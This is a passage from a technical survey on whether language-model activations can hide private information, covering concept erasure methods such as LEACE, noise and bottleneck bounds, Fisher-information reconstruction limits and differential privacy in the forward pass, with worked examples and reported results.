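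These methods would probably miss real shares. A transcoder feature switches on when a weighted sum of the layer's inputs is large. With two shares, a rule of that form predicts the bit correctly at most 75% of the time, and with 101 shares at most 55%. Sparse probing usually trains a linear classifier, which has no signal to learn from because no weighted sum of the shares is correlated with the bit. The successes of sparse probing show that many features are not stored as shares, but they don't rule out that some are. A direct search would have to test combinations of coordinates, and a layer with 4,096 coordinates has about 8.4 million pairs and 11 billion triples. Each test would need enough data to detect a nonlinear relationship.

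A learned code of this kind would also be weaker than secret sharing, because the network has no random bits and would have to use some other property of the prompt instead. For example, one coordinate might record whether the prompt has an even number of words, and another the XOR of that with whether the prompt mentions an illness. If half of the prompts that mention an illness have an even number of words, and so do half of those that don't, neither coordinate alone reveals whether the prompt mentions one. But an observer who knows the number of words can work this out from the second coordinate. The protection would also weaken if people began to write about illness in a standard form with a fixed number of words. And because the values are always the same for a given prompt, an observer could look them up in a table.

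### Secrets nobody listed

The probing theorem protects the entire input, so it also protects every property of the input, including ones the designer never thought of. Ordinary activations determine the prompt, so protecting the entire prompt is impossible for them. Someone who wants a narrower guarantee has to say which properties are secret.

Alhalawani and colleagues found a leak that such a list could miss. They trained a classifier to recognise 50 words, then gave it traces of words it had never seen. It could only output one of the 50, but its confidence was much higher for unseen medical words than for unseen random ones. An attacker could therefore infer that someone was discussing a medical topic without identifying the word.

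Researchers can't rely on a learned dictionary for a complete list of what a layer represents, because the list changes when they train the dictionary again. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained transcoders of different sizes on one layer of the model Gemma 3 4B. About 9,800 features in a dictionary of 32,000 had a close match in a second training run, compared with only 22,000 in a dictionary of a million. Features that correspond to a single neuron were the most likely to recur.

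### Values that depend on what people write

In a masked circuit, the random bits give the values on any t wires the same distribution for every input. Nobody has a comparable formula for the distribution of a trained network's activations, which depend on billions of learned weights and on the prompts people send.

The distributions researchers have observed are far from identical. Luo and colleagues found that the states at a given position form separate clusters, because the current token affects the state far more than earlier tokens do. When they changed "dog" to "cat" in the sentence "Look at the dog sitting on the floor", the state at that word changed much more than the states after it. This separation let their classifier recover tokens one by one. Alhalawani and colleagues measured the similarity of final states on a scale where 1 means two vectors point in the same direction. The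 average was 0.82 for the same keyword in different prompts, 0.71 for different keywords in otherwise identical prompts, and 0.60 when both differed.

How much an observer recovers also depends on the kind of text. In Badger's experiments with BERT large, an older language model, a decoder recovered 40% of the tokens in 16-token passages of general web text and 72% in passages from mathematical web pages, which are less varied.

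## Can one feature be provably erased from activations?

Ordinary activations generally determine the whole prompt, so nobody can promise that they reveal nothing. A developer can still try to hide one named feature, such as the patient's sex in the activations that the clinic shares with its scheduling tool. Concept erasure tries to do this by applying a function, called an eraser, to each activation vector before anyone else sees it. Some erasers can completely hide a feature from linear predictors with little compute. Hiding it from all observers is possible in principle, but the known proofs rest on assumptions that hold only roughly, if at all, for trained networks.

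### Equal averages defeat linear predictors

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) worked out exactly when linear predictors fail. A linear predictor outputs w·a + b, where a is the activation vector, w contains a weight for each coordinate of a, and b is a constant. A loss function scores this output against the true value of the feature. The activations linearly guard the feature if, for any convex loss, no linear predictor has a lower average loss than the best constant guess. A loss is convex if, for a given true value, the average loss of several predictions is at least the loss of their average. Squared error and the log loss that most classifiers minimise in training are both convex.

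Linear guardedness turns out to hold exactly when the average activation is the same for every value of the feature. For a yes/no feature S, let p be the share of inputs with S = 1, and let μ₁ and μ₀ be the average activations for S = 1 and S = 0. Then

Cov(A, S) = p(1 − p)(μ₁ − μ₀),

so equal averages are the same thing as zero covariance between the feature and every coordinate.

One direction of the proof uses the convexity of the loss, which implies that a predictor's average loss within each class is at least the loss of its average output. Because the predictor is linear, that average output depends only on the class's average activation. If both classes have the same average activation, the predictor's average output is the same for both, and always guessing that value does at least as well as the predictor.

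Conversely, if the covariance is nonzero, some linear predictor beats every constant under log loss. The best constant guess has zero weights, and changing them to a small w changes the loss by approximately −w·Cov(A, S). Small weights in the direction of the covariance therefore lower the loss.

### The smallest change that equalises the averages

Many erasers make the class averages equal. Replacing every activation with the same vector would do so, but it would also destroy everything else. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the smallest change in mean squared distance that any affine eraser (one that multiplies by a matrix and adds a constant) can make. It computes

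r(a) = a − W⁺PW(a − μ),

where μ is the average of all activations. Reading from right to left, the formula first subtracts this average. The matrix W then whitens the result, which means that it rescales and decorrelates the coordinates until every direction has variance 1. P keeps only the part that lies in directions correlated with the feature, and W⁺ undoes the whitening. Subtracting what remains from a removes that part and nothing else. W itself is the inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σ. The plus sign marks a pseudoinverse, a version of the inverse that also works when the activations never vary in some directions.

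A yes/no feature has only one direction to remove. With δ = μ₁ − μ₀, the formula becomes

r(a) = a − s(a)·δ, where s(a) = δᵀΣ⁻¹(a − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ.

The number s(a) is a linear classifier's score for the feature, scaled so that its averages in the two classes differ by 1. Subtracting s(a) times δ therefore makes the two class averages equal.

Whitening matters because coordinates are correlated. Suppose an activation has two coordinates, each with mean 0 and variance 2, and their covariance is 1. The first averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, and the second averages 0 in both. Setting the first coordinate to 0 would equalise the class averages, with a mean squared change of 2. LEACE instead replaces the first coordinate with half of the second, which is the best linear estimate of the first that has no covariance with the feature. This reduces the mean squared change to 1.5.

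The side effects can be small on real models. Belrose and colleagues used LEACE to erase gender from BERT's representations of short biographies. Linear classifiers could then identify gender no better than chance, while accuracy at predicting the person's profession fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. In another test on BERT, LEACE hid a word's part of speech from linear classifiers by removing 17 dimensions, whereas an earlier method removed 360 and still didn't fully hide it.

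### What a linear guarantee leaves readable

Suppose class 0 lies at the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class 1 at (1, −1) and (−1, 1), with both points of each class equally likely. Both class averages are (0, 0), so the covariance between activations and class labels is zero, P is zero, and LEACE returns every activation unchanged. Each coordinate is +1 half the time in either class, so neither coordinate alone reveals the class. But their product is 1 for class 0 and −1 for class 1, so an observer who multiplies them can identify the class every time.

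This is two-share masking in different notation. If +1 stands for the bit 0 and −1 for the bit 1, multiplication becomes XOR, and the coordinates are two random bits whose XOR is the class. Masking works only if the observer reads just one share. Linear guardedness still holds when the observer reads both shares, but it doesn't protect the class from an observer who multiplies them, which a small neural network can easily do.

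Linear guardedness doesn't imply security against a probe that reads a single wire. If a coordinate is 0 for one class and +1 or −1 with equal probability for the other, its average is 0 in both classes, yet reading that one wire reveals the class.

Some linear rules can also still predict the class. In the four-point example, an observer who answers "class 0" when the coordinates add up to more than 1, and "class 1" otherwise, is right for three of the four points. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because counting wrong answers is not a convex loss. Accuracy can be much further above chance. Suppose a single coordinate is always 0 for class 0, while for class 1 it is 1 nine times out of ten and −9 otherwise. Both averages are 0, so logistic regression learns nothing. But if the classes are equally common, an observer who answers "class 1" whenever the value is above 0.5 is right 95% of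 the time.

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, measured how much LEACE leaves behind in practice. They erased attributes such as high cheekbones from four image models' representations of face photographs. They scored each attacker by the probability that it ranks a random image with the attribute above a random image without it, so guessing scores 0.5. On the data they used to fit the eraser, a linear classifier scored exactly 0.5, as the theorem requires. On new images, linear attackers scored between 0.538 and 0.554, depending on the image model, because averages from one sample never match another sample exactly. Small neural networks scored between 0.863 and 0.903.

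The later layers of a language model are nonlinear too, so they can turn what LEACE leaves behind into a form that linear classifiers can detect again. Erasing a feature at one layer therefore doesn't guarantee that it stays erased. To remove a feature from a whole network, Belrose and colleagues fit one eraser per layer, in order, using activations that passed through the earlier erasers. When they removed part-of-speech information from LLaMA 7B this way, its prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text, while removing random directions made no difference. They left open whether a network trained under such a constraint would learn to store the feature nonlinearly.

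They also conjectured that nobody can feasibly hide a feature from all nonlinear observers without damaging the activations, unless they know in detail how the data are generated. In the worst case, the activations could contain the feature in encrypted form, and erasing a feature is probably at least as hard as finding it.

### Erasure against every observer

An eraser that protects against every observer must produce an output A′ that is independent of the feature, so that I(S; A′) = 0. A constant output achieves this trivially, so the difficulty lies in keeping other information. Basu Roy Chowdhury, Dubey and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure*, used earlier results on privacy to work out how much can survive. If the eraser sees only the activation, then A′ depends on S only through A, and

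I(A; A′) = I(S; A′) + I(A; A′ | S) = I(A; A′ | S) ≤ H(A | S).

The limit H(A | S) equals H(A) − I(S; A), so perfect erasure removes at least as many bits as the activations contained about the feature. For a balanced yes/no feature that the activations determine completely, the minimum loss is one bit, which is very little compared with what an activation vector can hold.

Reaching this limit requires stronger assumptions. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues assume that the activations take finitely many values and that each value occurs with only one value of the feature. The second assumption suits a feature determined by the prompt, such as whether the prompt contains a certain word, because different prompts almost always give different activations. It doesn't suit a patient's sex, since a man and a woman may write the same message.

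When the assumptions hold, the eraser can work by relabelling activations. Suppose the activations x₁ and x₂ occur only for men, and x₃ and x₄ only for women. In each group, the first value occurs in 70% of messages and the second in 30%. The eraser replaces x₁ and x₃ with z₁, and x₂ and x₄ with z₂. The output is then z₁ 70% of the time for both men and women, so it reveals nothing about sex. Someone who already knows the patient's sex can recover the original activation from the output, so the eraser removes no other information.

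This works because both groups have the same list of probabilities. If the lists differ, the eraser needs random numbers. Suppose women's messages split evenly between x₃ and x₄ instead. The eraser can treat x₂, x₃ and x₄ as before but turn x₁ into z₁ with probability 5/7 and into z₂ otherwise. Each output then occurs half the time in both groups. With equally many men and women, the output keeps about 0.70 bit of information about the original activation, compared with an upper limit of 0.94. For larger problems, finding the best random assignment is computationally hard, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues use an approximate search.

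Independence also depends on the mix of inputs. Suppose x₁ later makes up 90% of men's messages instead of 70%. The relabelling eraser then outputs z₁ for 90% of men's messages and 70% of women's, which gives an observer an advantage of 0.2.

The proof of zero leakage requires the exact probabilities of the activations, which nobody has for a trained network. Basu Roy Chowdhury and colleagues had to estimate them from samples when they erased gender from word vectors and religion from an OpenAI model's representations of online comments. Their classifiers found less leakage than with other erasure methods, but the proof doesn't cover these results.

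### Why a correlated feature costs accuracy

The limit H(A | S) weights every bit equally, but the task may depend on the information that the eraser has to remove. Suppose half of the clinic's patients are men, and 60% of men's messages are urgent, compared with 40% of women's. If the erased activations are independent of sex, the scheduling tool must flag the same proportion of messages from both groups. If it flags 50%, it gets at least 10% of each group's messages wrong. Any other proportion gives at least as many errors overall, so the tool is wrong about at least 10% of all messages, even if the original activations revealed urgency perfectly.

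No eraser can avoid this loss. It is also much larger than one would expect, given that a patient's sex carries only about 0.03 bit of information about urgency.

In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) simulated what happens as the correlation grows. Each artificial activation encoded three hidden numbers and a class, and they varied how strongly the class depended on the first number. After erasure, classifiers predicted the class only at chance level, however strong the dependence. The other two numbers remained almost fully recoverable, but the eraser removed more of the first number as its correlation with the class grew.

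Some of the damage from erasure is avoidable because it comes from how the network stores its features. Pont and Garth (2026), in *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations*, measured how much harder one concept becomes to read after LEACE erases another. They then transformed the representations to separate the unwanted concept from the task before applying existing erasers. Accuracy in the worst-performing group rose by 21.89 points on average, at comparable leakage.

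### How close trained erasers come

Simai and colleagues' eraser is the encoder of an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress and reconstruct data. It turns an activation vector into a code of 512 numbers, which is the erased version. The decoder is trained to reconstruct the original activations from the code and the true value of the feature. Because the decoder already has the feature, the code doesn't need to contain it. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for statistical dependence between the code and the feature. The penalty uses a measure called HSIC, which is zero only if the two are independent.

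In their main theorem, Simai and colleagues prove that the code retains H(A | S) bits about the activations, the most that perfect erasure allows, if the reconstruction is perfect, the code is independent of the feature, and the activations combine the feature with other content that is independent of it. Because the theorem assumes that the code is independent of the feature, it shows how much a perfect code keeps, not that training will hide the feature. A second result covers imperfect reconstruction, but it too limits only the loss of other content. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees do not cover the training procedure, which may never reach the ideal conditions.

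They therefore tested the codes with new classifiers, trained only after the eraser was fixed. On BERT's representations of biographies, these classifiers identified gender about 56% of the time, compared with 53.7% for always guessing the more common gender. Classifiers could still predict professions from the codes with about 74% accuracy. At a similar level of gender leakage, profession accuracy was only 56% with an earlier nonlinear method called Obliviator, or 61% when it could use the profession labels during training.

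In a second test, on tweets, the measured leakage depended on the attacker. The feature was whether a tweet was in African-American or Standard American English, which were about equally common. A neural network recognised the dialect 52.9% of the time, but a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the labels of the most similar examples, was right 57.3% of the time. By Fano's inequality, the codes must carry at least about 0.015 bit about the dialect. Although this bound is small, an observer with 101 tweets from one person could take a majority vote of the classifier's guesses and be right about 93% of the time, if the errors were independent.

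Simai and colleagues also ran a statistical test of independence on 20 samples of these tweets. If the codes were independent of the dialect, the test would reject independence in about one of the 20 samples. It rejected independence in none of them when each sample had 1,000 tweets, but in 13 when each had 5,000. The codes did depend slightly on the dialect, but the smaller samples didn't have enough tweets to detect it.

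An attacker may also do poorly because the eraser has only rearranged the information. Simai and colleagues tested an affine method called MiMiC, which matches the averages and covariances of two groups of activations, to make the activations for toxic prompts resemble those for harmless ones. Fresh attackers' accuracy at telling the two kinds apart fell from 86.8% to 71.3%. But MiMiC's map is invertible, so by the data processing inequality it can't remove any information. When the researchers undid the map, the attackers' accuracy was 84.9%. The autoencoder's map has no inverse, and accuracy against it stayed at 77.1%.

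*MUtE* (Saillenfest, 2026) uses a method closer to the relabelling example. It treats each value of the feature as a class and uses a separate invertible map to move each class's activations towards the same bell-shaped distribution. Each map repeatedly rotates the space and reshapes each coordinate, with the reshaping specific to the class. If the true class were always available, the distributions would converge, and the feature would disappear without any other loss. In practice, the eraser has to predict the class from the activations, and Saillenfest shows that wrong predictions prevent exact convergence. They may also move some activations into sparse regions, which could expose the people those activations came from while barely affecting an attack's overall accuracy.

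In Saillenfest's tests, new classifiers identified gender in biographies 53.2% of the time and dialect in tweets 50.2% of the time, about as well as guessing. Accuracy at predicting professions fell from 80.0% to 70.2%. The gender and dialect figures probably understate leakage, because Saillenfest kept adding steps to the eraser until a classifier's accuracy on validation data fell to the level of guessing. The classifiers came from the library scikit-learn, and according to Simai and colleagues, its basic neural network is weak enough to underestimate leakage.

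### Hidden overall, readable within a task class

Even a perfect eraser can leave a feature readable to someone who knows the right answer to the task. Suppose the clinic's activations contain a score that is 1 for urgent messages and 0 for others, and that it averages 0.6 for men and 0.4 for women. An eraser could equalise these averages by subtracting 0.2 from every man's score. But urgent messages would then score 0.8 for men and 1 for women, so anyone who knows that a message is urgent can tell the patient's sex from the score.

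He and colleagues proved that linear erasure can't escape this problem when the feature is correlated with the task. Let q be the share of inputs in task class 1. For task classes 0 and 1, let m₀ and m₁ be the average activations, ρ₀ and ρ₁ the shares of inputs that have the feature, and c₀ and c₁ the covariances between activations and feature within the class. Then

Cov(A, S) = (1 − q)c₀ + q·c₁ + q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀)(ρ₁ − ρ₀).

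LEACE makes the left-hand side zero. If the average activations still differ between the task classes and the feature is more common in one of them, the last term is nonzero. At least one within-class covariance must then be nonzero to cancel it, so a linear predictor can detect the feature in that class.

The same conflict affects erasure against all observers. If the output is independent of the feature but still informative about a correlated task, it can't also be independent of the feature within every task class. An eraser can fail this way even when the task and the feature are uncorrelated. For example, if they are independent random bits and the output is their XOR, the output alone reveals nothing about the feature, but anyone who also knows the task bit can work out the feature.

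An early sign of the problem appeared in the biography test of Belrose and colleagues, which compared how often a classifier recognised the professions of men and women who had the same job. The typical difference was 0.198 before erasure and still 0.158 afterwards, when the classifier was retrained on the new representations.

He and colleagues looked for this kind of leakage in 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, and the feature to hide was a chest tube, a sign that the patient has been treated. A pneumothorax was present in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without, so an attacker who knows only the diagnosis can reach a ranking score of 0.886 for detecting the tube. The table gives ranking scores for the attacks and the task, before and after two kinds of erasure. TC-LEACE is a version that He and colleagues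 designed to equalise the averages separately within each diagnosis.

| | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting the tube without knowing the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
| Detecting the tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Diagnosis by a linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Diagnosis by a neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

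LEACE leaves leakage that the usual checks would miss. Among images with the same diagnosis, an attacker still scores 0.771 after erasure. Yet a linear classifier scores exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser, and an attacker who isn't given the diagnosis scores 0.804, which is less than the diagnosis alone would give. TC-LEACE restores most of the linear classifier's accuracy on the task, but it protects no better against neural networks. The evidence for images without a pneumothorax is limited, because only 34 of them in each test set had a tube. In the face photographs, however, LEACE left over 90% of the leakage within task classes for all four image models.

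One existing defence subtracts the average effect of having the attribute from each representation, much like subtracting 0.2 from every man's score. With this defence, a neural network detected the tube among images with the same diagnosis better than it did with no defence, by 0.066 to 0.142 depending on the image model.

The clinic therefore has to decide what the scheduling tool may infer. If the tool learns the urgency anyway, the clinic can accept whatever urgency reveals about sex and use TC-LEACE to try to hide the rest within each level of urgency. If even that inference is unacceptable, the clinic can use LEACE, but the tool will have to make more mistakes about urgency. Both methods protect only against linear predictors. Against nonlinear attackers, He et al. recommend either a nonlinear eraser that works within task classes, which they did not build, or restrictions on who may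 access and use the data.

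## Can noise or a narrow bottleneck limit every observer?

Proofs that a concept has been erased apply only to linear predictors or to activations whose exact distribution the developer knows. Bounds based on random noise need neither restriction, because no decoder can undo the noise. A bottleneck that compresses each activation into a few bits also limits every decoder. Both must act where the observer can't look, such as on the user's own device, because an observer who reads the original activation avoids both limits.

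### How much noise hides a difference

Suppose an activation is one of two vectors, equally likely and a distance D apart, and the device adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate. The observer knows both vectors, as anyone with a copy of the model could. Only the noise along the line between the two vectors matters, since the noise in all other directions has the same distribution in both cases. The best observer picks the nearer vector and is right with probability

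Φ(D / 2σ),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 falls below z. To hold the observer to 55%, D/2σ must be 0.126, so σ must be about 4D. A hundred readings with fresh noise let the observer average the noise down tenfold, which raises the accuracy to about 90%.

| Noise per coordinate (σ) | Accuracy after one reading | Accuracy after 100 readings |
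|---|---|---|
| 0.74D | 75% | over 99.9% |
| 2D | 60% | 99.4% |
| 4D | 55% | 90% |
| 20D | 51% | 60% |

The device could reuse the same noise whenever a prompt repeats, so that repeats reveal nothing new. This doesn't help if a patient sends a hundred different messages that all relate to the same secret. To limit the observer to 55% accuracy over a hundred independent readings, σ would have to be about 40D.

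### Small signals in thousands of coordinates

Noise that swamps every single coordinate can still leave the whole vector readable, because it averages out across the coordinates instead of multiplying as it does across random shares. Take a vector of 4,096 coordinates and noise with ten times the standard deviation of the signal, which is a signal-to-noise ratio of 0.01 in terms of variance. Shannon's formula for a channel with Gaussian noise gives the most information that d such coordinates can carry:

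(d / 2) · log₂(1 + 0.01) = 2,048 × 0.01436 ≈ 29 bits.

Identifying one token among 128,000 takes only 17 bits. The 29 bits are an upper limit, and real activations may carry less, but the limit is plausible. If each of the 128,000 tokens had its own random vector of this strength, an observer could identify the right token about 97% of the time by comparing the noisy vector with all of them. Lowering the limit to one bit requires noise with a standard deviation about 54 times the signal's.

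The rest of the network receives the same noisy vector, so noise that hinders an attacker can also worsen the model's predictions. *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks* (Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh, 2026) measured both effects on LLaMA-2-7B, a language model whose first four layers ran on the user's device. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.1 at each of these layers, a trained attacker still identified 76% of the tokens in airline reviews, compared with 88% without noise. At a standard deviation of 0.5, the attacker identified only 17%, but the model's perplexity rose from 33 to 2,537. This means its next-token predictions were about as uncertain as a choice among 2,537 equally likely tokens.

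### Bounds on reconstruction error

Instead of asking which of two inputs the observer saw, one can ask how accurately anyone could rebuild the input. Maeng, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Bounding the Invertibility of Privacy-preserving Instance Encoding using Fisher Information*, derived a lower limit on the mean squared error of any reconstruction. Their encoder is the first part of a neural network with Gaussian noise added to its output. The bound depends on how strongly the output reacts to small changes in the input. If J is the matrix of these reactions (the Jacobian), the Fisher information matrix is

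F(x) = JᵀJ / σ².

For an input with d coordinates, the average of the diagonal entries, Tr(F)/d, summarises the leakage. An older theorem, the Cramér–Rao bound, guarantees an error of at least 1 divided by this average, but only for unbiased attackers, whose reconstructions are right on average for every input. Realistic attackers are biased towards likely inputs, because they can use what they already know, such as what a typical photograph looks like, when the activations reveal little.

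Maeng and colleagues therefore used the van Trees inequality, which adds a term for prior knowledge. Let S be the matrix that measures how sharply the probability of an input changes as the input changes. Then for any attack,

average squared error per coordinate ≥ 1 / (E[Tr F(x)]/d + Tr(S)/d).

For example, suppose the input is a single normally distributed number with variance 1, and the activation is that number plus noise with standard deviation 0.5. The Fisher information is 1/0.25 = 4 and the prior adds 1, so every attack has a mean squared error of at least 1/(4 + 1) = 0.2. The best attack reaches this value. Without the activation, the best guess has a mean squared error of 1.

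The noise need not ruin the model's accuracy if training allows for it. Maeng and colleagues set the noise so that the inverse of the average Fisher leakage was 10, and measured the accuracy of an image classifier that sorts small photographs into ten classes. Its normal accuracy was 92.7%. When the user's device ran only the first layer, adding the noise alone reduced accuracy to 10.7%, about the level of guessing. Training with noise, compressing the activations and rewarding a strong signal raised it to 74.4%. When the device ran about six blocks of the network, accuracy was 92.35%.

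### Counting what the encoder throws away

The 2023 bound adds up the Fisher information over all directions, so a single well-preserved direction can make the bound useless. Hwang, Li and Maeng (2026), in *Spectrum-Aware Bounds on Invertibility for Privacy-Enhancing Instance Encoding*, replaced it with

average squared error per coordinate ≥ (1/d) · Tr((E[F(x)] + S)⁻¹).

The old bound takes the trace of the information matrix and then inverts it, while the new one inverts the matrix first. For example, an input could be two independent normal numbers, each with variance 1, where the encoder passes on the first with noise of standard deviation 0.1 and discards the second. The Fisher information is then 100 for the first number and 0 for the second. The old bound gives 2/(100 + 2), or about 0.02. The new one gives half of (1/101 + 1), or about 0.505, which is exactly the error of the best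 attack.

As the noise in this example shrinks to nothing, the old bound falls to zero while the new one approaches 0.5, because nobody can recover a discarded number. Hwang and colleagues turned this into a separate bound for encoders without noise. Let U contain the directions that the encoder ignores for essentially every input. The average squared error per coordinate is then at least

(1/d) · Tr((UᵀSU)⁻¹).

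If no direction qualifies, this bound is zero. The bound therefore doesn't count a direction that an encoder ignores for only some inputs. A transformer layer adds its results to a vector of unchanged width, so it would normally have no qualifying direction and would need a bottleneck for the bound to be useful.

### Why the proofs need smooth data

Both papers assume that the inputs have a smooth probability density. This matters because an observer who knows that the input can take only certain values can round to the nearest one. For example, if the input is either +1 or −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25, the mean squared error based on the Fisher information alone would be at least 0.0625. But an observer who rounds the reading to the nearer value is wrong only about three times in 100,000, for a mean squared error of about 0.0001. Text prompts are also discrete, since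 each position holds one of finitely many tokens.

Digital images also lack a smooth density, so Maeng and colleagues added a little noise to the images themselves. The bounds then apply to the smoothed images. Their estimated bound held with smoothing noise of standard deviation 0.25, but on small colour photographs with noise of 0.01, an attack achieved a lower error than the supposed minimum. They suspect that they misestimated S, which is hard to estimate when the probability changes abruptly. They therefore recommend treating an inexact bound as a guideline.

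Hwang and colleagues estimated S with image generators that other researchers had trained, which gave more consistent estimates. They tested linear encoders and the first layers of image classifiers on handwritten digits and small photographs. No attack had an error below the bounds at their chosen settings. For linear encoders and artificial Gaussian data, the best possible attack had an error exactly equal to the bound. For deep trained encoders, the best attacks they tried had errors well above it, which could mean that the bound is loose or that the attacks are weak.

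Their bound without noise has the practical weakness that it depends on a chosen cutoff. They estimate the ignored directions from a sample of images, so a direction that the encoder ignores may appear slightly active. They therefore count a direction as ignored if its strength is below 0.0001 times that of the strongest direction. With a cutoff of 0.01, attacks broke the supposed bounds. With a cutoff of zero, the bounds always held in their tests but were very loose. Although the theorem covers all attacks, the evidence for the chosen cutoff is only that particular attacks failed.

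### A poor reconstruction can still reveal an attribute

Suppose a message corresponds to 1,000 independent numbers, each with variance 1, and the encoder passes on the first exactly and discards the other 999. The average squared error is at least 0.999, compared with 1 for an observer who sees nothing. Even with an error this high, every observer learns the patient's sex if the sign of the first number indicates it.

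A limit on reconstruction error doesn't limit how accurately an attacker can infer a single attribute, because the error averages over everything in the input and one attribute may be a tiny part of it. Maeng and colleagues leave attacks on attributes to future work. They also note that their bound is an average across inputs, so an attacker may reconstruct some people's data much more accurately than the bound suggests.

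A little information can also be enough for a good reconstruction. Hwang and colleagues averaged all the handwritten images of each digit. An observer who knows only which digit an image shows (about 3.3 bits) can use that digit's average as the reconstruction. For digits such as 0, 1 and 7, the average looked surprisingly close to the original. No encoder can prevent this and still let a server recognise the digits accurately.

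### Useful encodings can be told apart

A stronger promise would be that nobody can tell the encodings of two inputs apart. Carlini, Deng and colleagues (2020) proved in *Is Private Learning Possible with Instance Encoding?* that this promise conflicts with usefulness. In their test, an attacker chooses two inputs that have the same correct label, receives the encoding of one, and has to say which it is. Because the inputs share a label, the attacker's success can't be explained by the task requiring the encoding to distinguish them.

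The conflict is clearest for encodings that serve many tasks. Suppose a server can use an encoding to answer 100 unrelated yes/no questions about the input, each with only 60% accuracy. Two random inputs differ on about 50 of these questions. To tell which of the two was encoded, an observer can answer those 50 questions from the encoding and choose the input that matches more of the answers. If the errors are independent, this choice is right about 92% of the time. Each additional task makes the input easier to identify, and general-purpose activations are useful because they support many tasks.

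An encoder built for one task can avoid leaking anything beyond the correct label by outputting only that label. All inputs with the same label then have identical encodings. Carlini and colleagues proved that any private encoder for a single task must come close to doing this. Suppose a classifier gets 90% of encoded inputs right in both classes. Then either an efficient attack can distinguish encodings of inputs with the same label with about 85% accuracy, or someone can efficiently build a classifier for the original inputs that is 95% accurate. This is because if encodings within a class look alike, the classifier must have the same success rate on every input in the class. Encoding one input many times and taking a majority vote of the classifier's answers then gives the right label almost every time. If nobody can solve the task that well, the encoder must leak information that distinguishes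 inputs with the same label.

The theorems are much weaker for a whole training set encoded together. For a set of a million examples, the guaranteed attack beats blind guessing by only about one in three million. The theorems also don't rule out encodings that resist reconstruction, so Maeng and Hwang pursue that weaker goal.

Carlini and colleagues reconstructed the inputs of one prominent scheme, InstaHide. InstaHide mixes each private image with another private image and several public ones, then flips the signs of random pixels. Its designers had published 5,000 encodings of 100 private images as a challenge. The attackers removed the signs by taking absolute values, trained a network to recognise encodings with a common source, and combined the matching encodings. They recovered nearly identical copies of all 100 images.

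### Differential privacy in the forward pass

Differential privacy makes the promise of indistinguishability precise and lets the developer choose its strength. Du, Yue and colleagues (2023), in *DP-Forward*, apply it to activations. Their system adds noise on the user's device during the forward pass, the computation from input to output. If M(x) is the noisy activation for a text x, then for any two texts x and x′ and any set O of possible results,

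Pr[M(x) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ O] + δ.

A small ε means strong protection, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. This guarantee requires no assumption about what people write, and it covers observers with unlimited computing power. If a secret is equally likely to be yes or no, no observer can guess it with accuracy above (e^ε + δ)/(1 + e^ε). With δ = 0.00001, that limit is 52.5% for ε = 0.1 and 73.1% for ε = 1.

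The same limit applies to the scheduling task. If half of the clinic's messages are urgent and the device sends activations with ε = 1, no scheduling tool can classify urgency with more than 73.1% accuracy. Reaching 95% accuracy requires an ε of at least about 2.9, which would not rule out an observer identifying the patient's sex with 95% accuracy too. The true leakage may be far smaller, but differential privacy treats all differences between texts alike, so it can't guarantee that sex stays hidden while urgency is revealed.

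To fix the amount of noise, Du and colleagues need to know how far apart two activations can be. A transformer's attention modules give no such limit, since a small change in the input can cause an arbitrarily large change in the output. The device therefore rescales all the activations it sends for a text to a fixed total length C, so that no two texts can be more than 2C apart. The classical formula then requires noise with standard deviation

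σ = 2C · √(2 ln(1.25/δ)) / ε.

With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, the noise has a standard deviation of about 9.7C in every coordinate. If the device sends one vector of 768 numbers, the width of BERT-Base, the noise vector is about 270 times as long as the activation. Du and colleagues derive a sharper formula that needs less noise, but the noise is still much larger than the activation.

They report accuracy close to that of an unprotected model on three language tasks, at what they describe as a moderate privacy level. Adding the noise late in the network helps because the activations may by then need to contain little more than the answer to one question, and because training can adapt the model to the noise. The noise lowered the success rate of text-recovery attacks by up to 88 percentage points, and that of an attack that infers a sensitive attribute by about 41 points on average. These reductions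 were measured for particular attacks, and only the guarantee given by ε applies to all attacks.

When the device runs only the first layer or two, the full guarantee reduces the model's accuracy too much, so Du and colleagues offer a weaker one that covers texts differing in a single token. It protects less as the number of differing tokens grows. With ε = 1 for one token, two texts that differ in ten tokens can have an ε of 10 between them, which could let an observer tell them apart with more than 99.99% accuracy. Repeated use also weakens the guarantee because, under the simplest accounting, the values of ε add up each time the device sends new noisy activations for the same text.

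*Ask in the Crowd* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes protection depend on distance by replacing ε with ε times the distance between two texts' embeddings. With ε = 1, the guarantee limits an observer to 62% accuracy for texts at distance 0.5, but permits nearly perfect accuracy at distance 10. Weaker protection for distant texts allows much less noise. Hwang and colleagues object that a given distance often has no clear meaning. For example, a small distance might separate two wordings of a request or the names of two illnesses.

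Liu and colleagues also hide the real query among several invented ones that share its beginning. The device shuffles them and the server answers them all. In their analysis, the privacy loss for the rest of the query shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of candidates. The invented queries must be believable, because a server that can rule most of them out has few candidates left. As of November 2026, Liu and colleagues still describe the balance between privacy, quality and speed as an open problem.

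### Noise fitted to a known distribution

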